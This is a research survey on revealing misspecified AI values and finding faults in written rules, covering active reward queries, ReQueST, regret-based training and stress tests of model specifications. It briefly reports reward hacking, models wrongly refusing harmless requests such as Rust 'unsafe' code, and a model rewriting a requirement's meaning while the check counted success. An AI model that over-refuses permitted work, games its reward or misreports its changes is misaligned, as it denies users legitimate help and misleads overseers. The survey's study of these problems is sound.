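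In their example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts a reward function until her assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best one available. Her function penalizes price and stops but not overnight flights, which she forgot about because the assistant never wrongly picked one. The assistant later books an overnight flight that she doesn't want. Active inverse reward design would offer her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she would have chosen, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight.

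Small questions can therefore reveal more in the long run. If ten reward functions all lead to different behavior, the question of which is best has ten possible answers. Comparing them in pairs can reveal the full ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Mindermann and colleagues propose two kinds of question. A *discrete query* lists a few reward functions. The program starts with a random one and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the information gain, until the list is long enough. A *feature query* fixes most of a reward function's weights and asks the designer to set the rest, perhaps with sliders that show how the behavior changes. The program chooses which weights to leave open and can also choose the values of the fixed ones.

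They tested this with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing flights and navigating a small grid, and measured regret in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small queries gave lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions, though larger queries did better at first. Choosing queries by information gain worked better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as uncertainty fell. Building each query one reward function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

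One of their experiments shows that low uncertainty can be misleading. The intended reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of the program assumed a simple weighted sum. It became confident but still had high regret in new environments. A version that allowed for combinations did well, even though all its questions were about weighted sums.

The method also can't learn about anything missing from its one training environment, such as the lava in the original inverse reward design example. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) asks the same question in several environments and collects a separate answer for each. In a simulated grid world, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward function. With ten environments in a batch, one question with ten answers was enough.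 When each new batch introduced features the robot had never encountered, the program needed about 40 answers. Liampas also tried to save effort by asking for one answer per batch, but the posterior didn't converge on a reward function, since the best option in one environment could be the worst in another.

The "risk-averse" part protects people while the robot is still learning. The planner samples reward functions from the posterior and subtracts the variance of their rewards from the average, so the robot avoids places where the sampled rewards vary widely. This made the robot more predictable, but it sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored routes that were safe enough and much more rewarding, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". The answers in these tests were also simulated.

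### Proposing whole environments

He and Dragan's assisted reward design searches for new environments directly. Ideally, the program would choose environments that lead to the best behavior after deployment, by maximizing

E[R\*(ξ(w, M))].

Here M is an environment that the robot will meet after deployment, w is a reward function drawn from the final posterior, ξ(w, M) is the best trajectory in M according to w, and R\* is the intended reward. Nobody can calculate this quantity, because doing so requires knowing both R\* and the future environments. He and Dragan use information gain as a substitute, reasoning that a robot that knew R\* exactly would have no regret in any environment.

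1. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments chosen so far.
2. The program treats it as a proxy reward and updates the posterior by inverse reward design, using particles.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from a development set of about 274,000.
4. It estimates the information gain from each candidate and proposes the one with the highest.
5. The designer watches how the robot behaves there under the current reward function and revises it.

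The program keeps step 4 manageable by looking only one question ahead and assuming that the designer's next reward function will be exactly the intended one.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among two other vehicles and two traffic cones. They compared it with proposing either random environments or "difficult" ones, in which the other vehicles and cones are close to the car. With simulated designers, the environments chosen to be informative led to lower regret than either alternative. Some of them looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with just two other vehicles, where the current reward function made the car crash. Crowded scenes tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had already fixed.

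They then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Each expert spent ten minutes getting to know the features and then designed reward functions over four rounds with each method. Since nobody knew the experts' intended rewards, He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- braking, accelerating or steering with uncomfortable force
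- hitting another vehicle
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane

Reward functions designed with the information-based method led to the fewest violations on average in new environments. The experts also rated the car's behavior in the proposed environments. Based on their ratings, the environments chosen by the information-based method were edge cases more often than the "difficult" ones.

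Some of the behavior that experts rated worst, including several near-collisions, broke none of the seven rules, so a program that searched only for rule violations would have skipped those environments. Tailgating would also pass all seven tests. These gaps are a good argument for showing behavior to a person even when designers have a long list of automatic tests. The study was small, though, and its participants knew robotics well. They also watched only the behavior produced by their own current reward function, so the results support the choice of environments but do not show whether seeing rival behaviors side by side would have helped them more.

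### Building hypothetical situations

Choosing from a set of environments works only if the candidates act differently in at least one of them. Reddy and colleagues generate such environments with ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). In their trolley problem, for example, ReQueST can construct the rare situation where more people are on the current track but at least one is on the other, which distinguishes a candidate that judges by outcomes from one that forbids certain acts.

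It first learns a model of the environment from recorded behavior, which lets it predict what would follow from any sequence of actions. It also trains an ensemble of reward models on the user's labels so far. Then it adjusts the situations and actions in an imagined trajectory to maximize one of four objectives:

- *Uncertainty* is the average disagreement between the members of the ensemble.
- *High predicted reward* can expose reward hacking, because the user may see that the supposedly excellent behavior is bad.
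- *Low predicted reward* produces examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data, so that the user can confirm or correct them.
- *Novelty* is the distance from trajectories the user has already labeled.

The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program retrains the reward models. Only the first objective selects for disagreement between candidates. The second can reveal a mistake that every member of the ensemble shares, which disagreement can't reveal. In a navigation task, for example, the demonstrations led up and to the right toward a goal, and the reward model predicted that going further in the same direction would be good. The first high-reward trajectories went to the far corner, where the simulated user labeled them neutral.

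An unconstrained optimizer may produce scenes that make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J is the chosen objective and p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the learned model. A higher λ makes trajectories more realistic but limits exploration. The best λ depended on the task. In the navigation task, λ had to be low because the revealing situation would never occur in training. In a car-racing game, the best results came from requiring every step to follow the learned model.

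Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task to make ordinary experience misleading. The agent trained far from a trap and then had to start next to it. With simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states without visiting any of them. Baseline methods, which could get feedback only on trajectories from the training environment, recognized none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. When training and testing conditions matched, ReQueST did no better than the baselines in this task or in one on recognizing handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse. In the car-racing game it beat them even under matching conditions, mostly because the baselines' trajectories lacked variety and rarely included unsafe states. Imagined situations therefore seem most useful when ordinary experience leaves out something important.

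In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to provide data for the environment model. Contractors spent another 10 hours watching clips generated by that model and drawing a curve for each to rate the behavior at every moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 showed actions chosen for high or low predicted reward.

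The resulting agent collected two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and those that remained were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The curves were much more useful than simple labels, which produced an agent that collected barely one apple.

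These results show that people can give useful feedback on imagined behavior, at least when the danger is as obvious as a cliff. Rahtz and colleagues note that the approach assumes people can recognize unsafe states. The study did not use the uncertainty objective, so it doesn't test whether people can resolve disagreements between rival reward models.

### Making rare situations more common in training

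Regret can also guide training without an overseer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare ordinary training with *minimax regret* training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret. In one of their mazes, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, its regret is highest in the few levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks those levels more often.

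They prove two results, with rewards scaled so that totals lie between 0 and 1. The first concerns ordinary training that stops when the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, the agent may pursue the wrong goal in every level, because the levels where this loses reward are too rare to lower its average by more than ε. The second result is that an agent within ε of the best minimax regret stays within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of the available levels.

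In practice, the adversary stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. In the cheese maze, this replay let the agent learn the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. A stronger adversary also made small edits to stored levels. Given the exact regret, it kept the agent from learning the wrong goal in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

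Designers rarely know the exact regret, because it depends on the best possible score in each level. They usually use the agent's highest score there in its place. In a task with keys and chests, the agent seldom reached a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimate was unreliable and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. An adversary also can't replay a situation that never comes up, unless its edits can create it.

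When designers are unsure of the reward, they could calculate the current policy's regret under each rival value hypothesis and show an overseer the levels where that regret is largest. This would combine the adversary's search with Wilde and colleagues' reason for asking.

### Whether careful selection beats chance

Most of these methods did better than random selection in small simulated worlds, but the record for language models is mixed. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that selecting by disagreement worked no better than chance for reward models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, with AI judges comparing pairs of the model's own responses. One version chose the pairs at random, while the other chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then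 the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in quality.

Actively selecting the pairs did little or nothing to increase how often judges preferred the trained model to the original, and each round took about 20 times as long. The exception was Gemma-2B, a weaker model. With random selection, some of its training runs collapsed, and its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, but its accuracy hardly changed with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

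Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had more success in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 models in 12 families, used an ensemble to estimate the quality of each response, and had a language model judge the selected pairs. The best methods chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. With as little as one-sixth of the data, these methods produced datasets that matched or beat those built by fixed rules. They also did better than methods that chose the pairs with the most uncertain outcome.

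The variety of responses may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A model may learn little from a random pair of responses when the pair comes from 30 models of very different ability, whereas Oh and colleagues drew every pair from one model. But both studies measured how well the selected pairs trained a model, and a pair that is good for training may be useless for testing value hypotheses. If every hypothesis predicts that the same response is much better, the overseer's answer will not help distinguish between the hypotheses.

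Evidence from human labels is scarcer and less favorable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several methods on simulated control tasks. With simulated labels, the paper's active method usually matched or beat the other algorithms. With labels from a crowd of people, no method did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones. This may be because the labels came from many annotators, while the paper's method was designed for one. Noise could also explain the result, since *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data.

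Selection also helps more when the distinguishing situations are rare. If a fraction q of situations separates the hypotheses, an overseer who judges random situations will need 1/q of them on average to reach the first that does. When q is one half, that is only two situations, so a search would help little. If only one building in 200 separates the parcel robot's hypotheses, the overseer would have to judge about 200 buildings on average to find one. A program could instead run the candidates through the same buildings in simulation and show the overseer only the one where their routes differ.

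## Comparing language models to find faults in written rules

The searches described so far look for situations that reveal what people want, but similar searches can find faults in a document. AI companies write *model specifications*, which describe how a model should behave, and use them in training. If a specification is unclear or contradicts itself, models trained to follow it may respond differently to the same request. Zhang and colleagues adapted query by committee to look for such faults, so the specification's writers need to answer the resulting questions.

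Suppose the parcel robot's designers write two rules: take the fastest route, and never cross a private room. In building B, route P is the fastest but crosses a private room, while route Q avoids private rooms but is slower. If some robots take P, others take Q, and an inspector finds that both break a rule, the rules are probably at fault, because no route satisfies both. An inspector who saw only robots taking P would probably blame the robots.

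### Building the scenarios

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to language models in five steps.

1. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Three language models wrote a user request for each pair that forces a trade-off between the two values. They also wrote two variants of each request, in which the user leans toward one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios.
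3. Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI.
4. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). An automated step then matched each model's answer to the closest description. Asking a model directly for a number had given inconsistent results.
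5. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and took the larger of the two as the disagreement.

In one scenario, a user about to present to a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The two values are task adherence and business optimization, and a model can either write the promise or warn that the savings are uncertain.

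In symbols, the disagreement on request x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = maxᵥ SD({rᵢᵛ : i in M}),

where rᵢᵛ is model i's score for value v. Suppose five models score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 for task adherence, and 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for business optimization. The standard deviations are 1.83 and 0.49, so D is 1.83. Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement as high from 1.5 upward, which ensures that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. After they thinned out similar requests, 43,960 scenarios had high disagreement among all twelve models and 26,295 had high disagreement among the five OpenAI models.

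### Checking the answers against the specification

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these disagreements pointed to faults in a real document. They chose the OpenAI Model Spec (April 11, 2025 version) because it was the only detailed specification then public. They gave three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full text, a request and an OpenAI model's answer. Each judge called the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

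The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues also sampled scenarios at different levels of disagreement among the OpenAI models. All five failed in 0.7% of scenarios at the lowest level and 9.7% at the highest.

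They see unanimous failure as a sign of a faulty specification, because the more varied the answers are, the more likely it should be that one of them complies. Some of the examples fit this explanation well. In one, a request had both legitimate research uses and possible harms, so answering it broke the safety rules, but refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. In another, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer emphasized fairness and another emphasized the market, and the judges found that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. The specification didn't make clear what a neutral answer would be.

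The figures are weaker evidence than the examples. Disagreement was associated with failures in general, not just unanimous ones. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random ones (1.1/23.9) and 6.2% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed (5.1/82.1). With samples of this size, that difference could easily be chance. Disagreement may therefore mostly identify difficult requests, which each model is more likely to fail for whatever reason. A writer looking for contradictions would still have to read the scenarios, and even at the highest level of disagreement about nine in ten would not be unanimous failures.

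### How reliable the judges are

Those rates depend on the AI judges, which often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. On average, two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time. If they had flagged answers at random at their average rate of 40%, they would have agreed about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

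The rate of unanimous failure also depends heavily on the voting rule. At the highest level of disagreement, it would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7% if a single judge's flag had been enough to fail an answer.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from carelessness. They treat the disagreements as further evidence that the rules are unclear.

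That is reasonable, but it makes the failure rate harder to interpret. An "ambiguous" verdict counts toward failure, so all five models can fail without any of them clearly breaking a rule. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. Zhang and colleagues read examples themselves, but the headline rates came from the model judges.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, compared AI judgments with those of people. They wrote 20 university policies on free speech and collected 20 real campus controversies. For each policy, 30 US adults decided whether it permitted or prohibited what had happened in each case. If x̄ is the average judgment, from 0 for prohibited to 1 for permitted, the disagreement on a case is

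d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. A policy's ambiguity is its average d over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues then had a language model play 30 invented people with different views. The resulting ranking of the policies correlated at 0.48 with the ranking from real people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker correlation, even when the prompt told it to imagine cases on which people might disagree. Working through specific cases seems to help, but simulated readers match real ones only moderately, and the comparison covers a single topic.

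### Disagreement that has nothing to do with the text

Even perfect judges would not show why the models' answers differed. The twelve models come from four companies, so disagreement among them may just reflect the companies' different aims. For example, Claude models tended to emphasize ethical responsibility and OpenAI models efficiency. Comparing only OpenAI models largely avoids this problem, but those models still differ in size and training. GPT-4o, for example, first came out in 2024, before OpenAI published the version of the specification used in the test.

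Several of Zhang and colleagues' own examples have causes outside any specification:

- A user asked for code that uses the "unsafe" feature of Rust, a programming language. This is an ordinary feature with an alarming name. Larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.
- Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, while Claude 4 Sonnet did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute such refusals to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. Rewriting the specification would not change what the filter blocks.
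- Grok 4 told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues consider this a clear fault in the model.

The pattern of disagreement can help in deciding whether to examine a model or the text of the rules first. Zhang and colleagues call an answer an outlier if its score differs by at least 4 points from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. An outlier is a good reason to start with the model that gave it. An even split among models from one company is a better reason to examine the text, although differences in the models' size or training could also cause the split.

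Some variation may also be harmless or intended. When a user asked how to build self-defense tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused, and the judges passed them all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification lacks the detail to separate better answers from worse ones, but its writers might have chosen to leave that judgment to the model.

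Agreement among models can also hide a conflict in the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The judges flagged every refusal, because the specification also includes an instruction to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. A search limited to high-disagreement scenarios would have missed this conflict between accuracy and openness to any viewpoint.

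Models can also agree on an answer that follows the rules but isn't what people want. Suppose the robot's designers resolve the contradiction in their rules by giving the privacy rule priority over speed. Every robot then takes route Q in building C, and the inspector passes them all. Route Q carries a risk of collision, but the rules don't mention collisions, so neither the robots' behavior nor the inspection reveals the omission.

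### The 2026 version of the specification

The stress test's results apply to a document that OpenAI has since changed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, built on five values for models: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on using context to work out what people intend.

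The new version may have fixed some of the contradictions from 2025, but it still requires trade-offs. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The rules on whose instructions take priority are largely unchanged, and the five values often conflict. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Forced trade-offs would be a good test of that criticism.

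Such a test would need new answers from current models and new judgments against the current text. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites the 2025 results as evidence for the value of stress tests but does not replicate them. A new test could also cover more companies, comparing each company's models against its own specification. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish these documents.

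### Rival readings of software requirements

Software engineers face a similar problem when they turn written requirements into programs, but they can often translate a requirement into formal logic and calculate exactly where two readings differ. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) did this with 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood.

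1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement into logic five times, independently.
2. For each pair of translations, a program called a solver searched for a state of the machine that one allowed and the other ruled out. If no such state existed in either direction, the two translations meant the same thing.
3. If the solver found such a state, the language model used it to rewrite the requirement more precisely.
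4. The process repeated until all five translations agreed.

One requirement limited air in the blood line to 0.2 mL when the flow was "0 to 200 mL/min", and another limited it to 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The solver found that the translations differed on which limit applied at exactly 200 mL/min. The rewritten requirements put 200 in the lower range, so the limit there is 0.2 mL.

A flow of exactly 200 mL/min is a distinguishing situation that an engineer could settle in seconds, but in the experiment the language model settled it. The process flagged 12 of the 64 requirements at the start and none after the rewriting. This shows that the same model now translates each requirement consistently, but not that the new wording matches what the author meant.

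In at least one case, the rewriting changed the meaning. The original requirement had a pump deliver an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume", while the new one has it deliver the drug "at exactly the set rate" and omits volume. All five translations of the new version agree, so the change counts as a complete success by this measure. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they did not directly measure faithfulness to the author's intent. Their design ends with a person reviewing the new wording, but the experiment did not test whether reviewers notice changes like this one.

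They also showed that a consistent set of requirements can be badly wrong. They made a faulty version of each requirement, including one that reversed the response to dialysis fluid that is too cold. In all 64 cases, the solver found no contradiction with the other requirements. Comparing each faulty version with the original exposed 63 of the faults, but someone writing a new specification has no correct original to compare it with.

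Agreement between translations can also come from a shared mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Out of 30 translations by one model, 8 had the same error, which allowed the answer −1 even when such a position existed. Only 5 were correct, so choosing the most common version would have meant choosing the error.

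Dai and colleagues try to reduce shared mistakes by having the model translate each task into two artificial languages with different structures. When both translations were wrong, they had the same error 21.9% of the time on one set of tasks, compared with 25.2% for two translations into the same language. On a harder set, the rates were 5.7% and 10.1%.

Comparing the two artificial languages also revealed an ambiguity that repeated direct translation had nearly hidden. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but it doesn't cover the case where the first word is empty. Of 22 valid direct translations, 13 required the answer "true" in that case, and the main group requiring "false" had only 2. In one artificial language, 8 of 10 translations required "false", while in the other all 10 required "true". Either language alone would have made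 the answer look settled, but their disagreement left a simple question that Dai and colleagues emphasize only the user can answer.

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks users this kind of question about timing requirements. In one example, signal x₂ must decrease "for the next 30 seconds" if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some point between seconds 10 and 150. The program generates several formal readings, translates them back into ordinary language, and asks the user when the 30 seconds begin. In an evaluation with people, it clarified 93.8% of defective requirements on average.

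Even the right answer can get lost in the final translation. In Fang and colleagues' worked example, the user explains that x₂ should decrease by 0.5 and that the 30 seconds begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The program then produces the formula

F[10, 150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30](x₂ < 0.5).

The paper defines F as "at some time in this interval" and G as "throughout this interval", so the formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 from second 0 to second 30, even if x₁ doesn't exceed 0.2 until second 100. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to decrease by 0.5. The user should therefore see an example of what the final formula allows, as well as the reworded requirement.

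The strongest check on whether an ambiguity matters is to run programs that different teams wrote from the same text. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, ran this check on the standards behind 5G mobile networks. They distinguish two kinds of fault. A *gap* is a situation for which the text gives no rule, so a new rule is needed. In a *fork*, the text allows two or more incompatible responses, and the fix is tighter wording or an explicit choice between them.

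The system proposed 197 gaps and forks, and experts who read the standards accepted 185. In tests on two independent implementations, 60 of the findings led to different behavior. In one case, a valid command to end a phone's data sessions included an outdated session number. One implementation ended a single session, but the other cut the phone's entire connection.

These results are better evidence of faults in a text than the rates from the Model Spec test, because people read the passages and the consequences were observable. They also depended on giving the language model a structured way to search. When Dang and colleagues gave capable models the whole standards without that structure, fewer than half of the models' findings held up. In about a third, the models reported a mistake where the standard had deliberately allowed freedom.

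## Whether side-by-side behavior helps people spot wrong values

A program can find a revealing situation and generate the behavior that follows from each value hypothesis, but this is useful only if seeing the results helps people judge better. Researchers have tested this mainly with simulated robots and game-playing agents. People were clearly better at deciding whether a robot's plan fit a given set of priorities when they saw alternatives. There is weaker evidence that seeing alternatives helps people work out an agent's values from its behavior, and it seems to help little with predicting the agent's next action.

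### Judging a robot's route

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) reports the most direct test. Much like the parcel robot, its simulated robot delivers packages in a building and has to limit travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. Participants decided whether the robot's proposed route was the best one for a particular set of priorities.

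The program looks for one alternative route for each objective that the proposed route could improve on. For objective i, such as collisions, it sets a target θᵢ below the proposed route's value and finds the plan that

minimizes Σⱼ≠ᵢ kⱼCⱼ + kᵢ′Cᵢ, subject to Jᵢ ≤ θᵢ.

Cⱼ is the plan's cost on objective j, and kⱼ is the weight the robot gives that objective. Jᵢ is the plan's expected value on objective i, here the number of collisions, and kᵢ′ is a small weight. The result is a sensible plan for someone who cares more about objective i than the robot does. If the target is too close to the proposed route's value, the two routes may be hard to tell apart. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a more distant target. The program may miss this target, but it incurs a penalty if it does.

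Suppose the parcel robot follows H1 and proposes route P in building C, where no route is faster. Q is the quickest route that crosses fewer private rooms, and only R lowers the risk of collision, so the program would show Q and R. It would describe each using a fixed template, which for Q would read roughly: "I could cross two fewer private rooms by taking route Q instead. However, this would take 3 minutes longer. I decided not to do that because the privacy is not worth the extra time." The overseer learns what each choice would gain and lose, and which trade-off the robot has made.

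The wording depends on how people measure each objective. The text gives travel time in minutes and collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the text gives the number of places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive" instead of a total penalty.

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers to basic checks. Of the 99 who remained, 49 saw only the proposed route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives, with the text. Each person answered three questions from a set of 48. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned its route with priorities that differed from the participant's.

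The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Sukkerd and colleagues also write that people who saw them were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but that is a claim about probability, not odds. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p). A probability of 44% therefore means odds of about 0.8, and multiplying those by 3.8 gives odds of about 3. That is a probability of 75%, or 1.7 times the original 44%. For someone who starts at 68%, being 3.8 times more likely to be correct would require a probability far above 100%.

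The probabilities come from the regression in the paper,

log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.75 + 1.34E − 1.01M,

where E is 1 for people who saw the alternatives and M is 1 when the robot's priorities differed from the participant's. For an average participant and an average question, it gives these results:

| Robot's priorities | Correct without alternatives | Correct with alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
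| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without alternatives, people accepted 68% of the routes that suited their priorities and 56% of those that didn't, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With alternatives, they accepted 89% of the suitable routes and 25% of the unsuitable ones. The alternatives did more than make people suspicious, since suspicion alone would have led them to reject more of the suitable routes too.

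People answered less accurately when the robot had the wrong priorities, but they were just as confident. Seeing the alternatives raised their confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a moderate effect.

The main limitation is that participants did not use their own values. Each received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, to apply to the routes. They could use a calculator, and all had passed a test on applying such prices. With the alternatives on screen, a person given H2's prices could add up 13 for P and 8 for Q and reject P. Without them, the person would first have to find Q on the map. The experiment therefore shows that people benefit when a program finds the better option for them, but not that they would recognize that option without a price list, as a real overseer must.

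The alternatives are also limited to the objectives in the robot's model. If the designers had forgotten to include collisions, the program would offer Q in building C but never R, because R is slower than Q and crosses more rooms.

### Watching two agents diverge

An overseer may want to compare two whole policies instead of two plans for one trip. The policies could differ in thousands of situations, so someone has to choose a few to show. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents a program called DISAGREEMENTS that chooses the situations and produces short video clips showing both agents together.

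1. One agent, the Leader, acts in a simulation. At every step, the program checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take.
2. When the actions differ, the program saves the situation and lets the Disagreer continue on its own for a few steps.
3. It then returns to the saved situation and follows the Leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten runs, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.
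5. The program ranks the pairs of branches and shows the top five, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

The ranking compares where the two branches end. If V_L and V_D are the Leader's and the Disagreer's own estimates of how good a situation is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the importance of a disagreement is

|[V_L(end of L) + V_D(end of L)] − [V_L(end of D) + V_D(end of D)]|.

This excludes differences that soon stop mattering, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right when both lead to the same place.

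Amitai and Amir compared these clips with clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier program that summarizes each agent separately. HIGHLIGHTS picks situations in which the agent's best action is much better than its second best. Two good agents often choose the same action in such situations, so their summaries can look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere.

In the first experiment, 74 people watched pairs of agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and chose the better player. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 50,000 and 55,000. In all three comparisons, people who saw the disagreement clips chose the better player significantly more often than people who saw separate summaries of each agent. A clip in one of the separate summaries showed the best agent jumping back and forth between logs, which misled viewers into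 thinking it was indecisive.

That experiment tested whether people could recognize skill. The second experiment is closer to value misspecification because its three agents had different reward functions. All three drove on a highway and received rewards for avoiding collisions. FastRight also received rewards for speed and for using the right-hand lane, ClearLane for speed and for distance from the car ahead, and SocialDistance for distance from all nearby vehicles. Forty-five people saw both kinds of clips and answered questions about which trait was more dominant in each agent.

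The results were mixed. When people compared FastRight with SocialDistance, they did significantly better with the disagreement clips than with the HIGHLIGHTS clips, but Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show SocialDistance only in the right-hand lane. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with the disagreement clips, although the difference was not statistically significant. In those clips, ClearLane had no cars in its lane and could drive faster than FastRight, so it seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. The clips were accurate but didn't show how ClearLane drove behind another car.

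Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction. In the first, people who saw the disagreement clips were much better at the task but did not feel surer of their answers. In both experiments, the disagreement clips came from different situations than the other clips and also showed the agents together, so Amitai and Amir can't say how much the side-by-side view contributed by itself.

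### Telling different values from different skill

The ranking formula may explain why the clips worked better for skill than for values. Suppose a fast driver and a cautious one choose different actions, and each rates its own final position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. The combined ratings are 1.2 for both positions, so the importance is zero, even though the two drivers strongly disagree. Now suppose one driver crashes, and both rate the crash at 0.1 and the other position at 0.9. The combined ratings are 0.2 and 1.8, so the importance is 1.6, and the formula ranks the crash above the disagreement about values.

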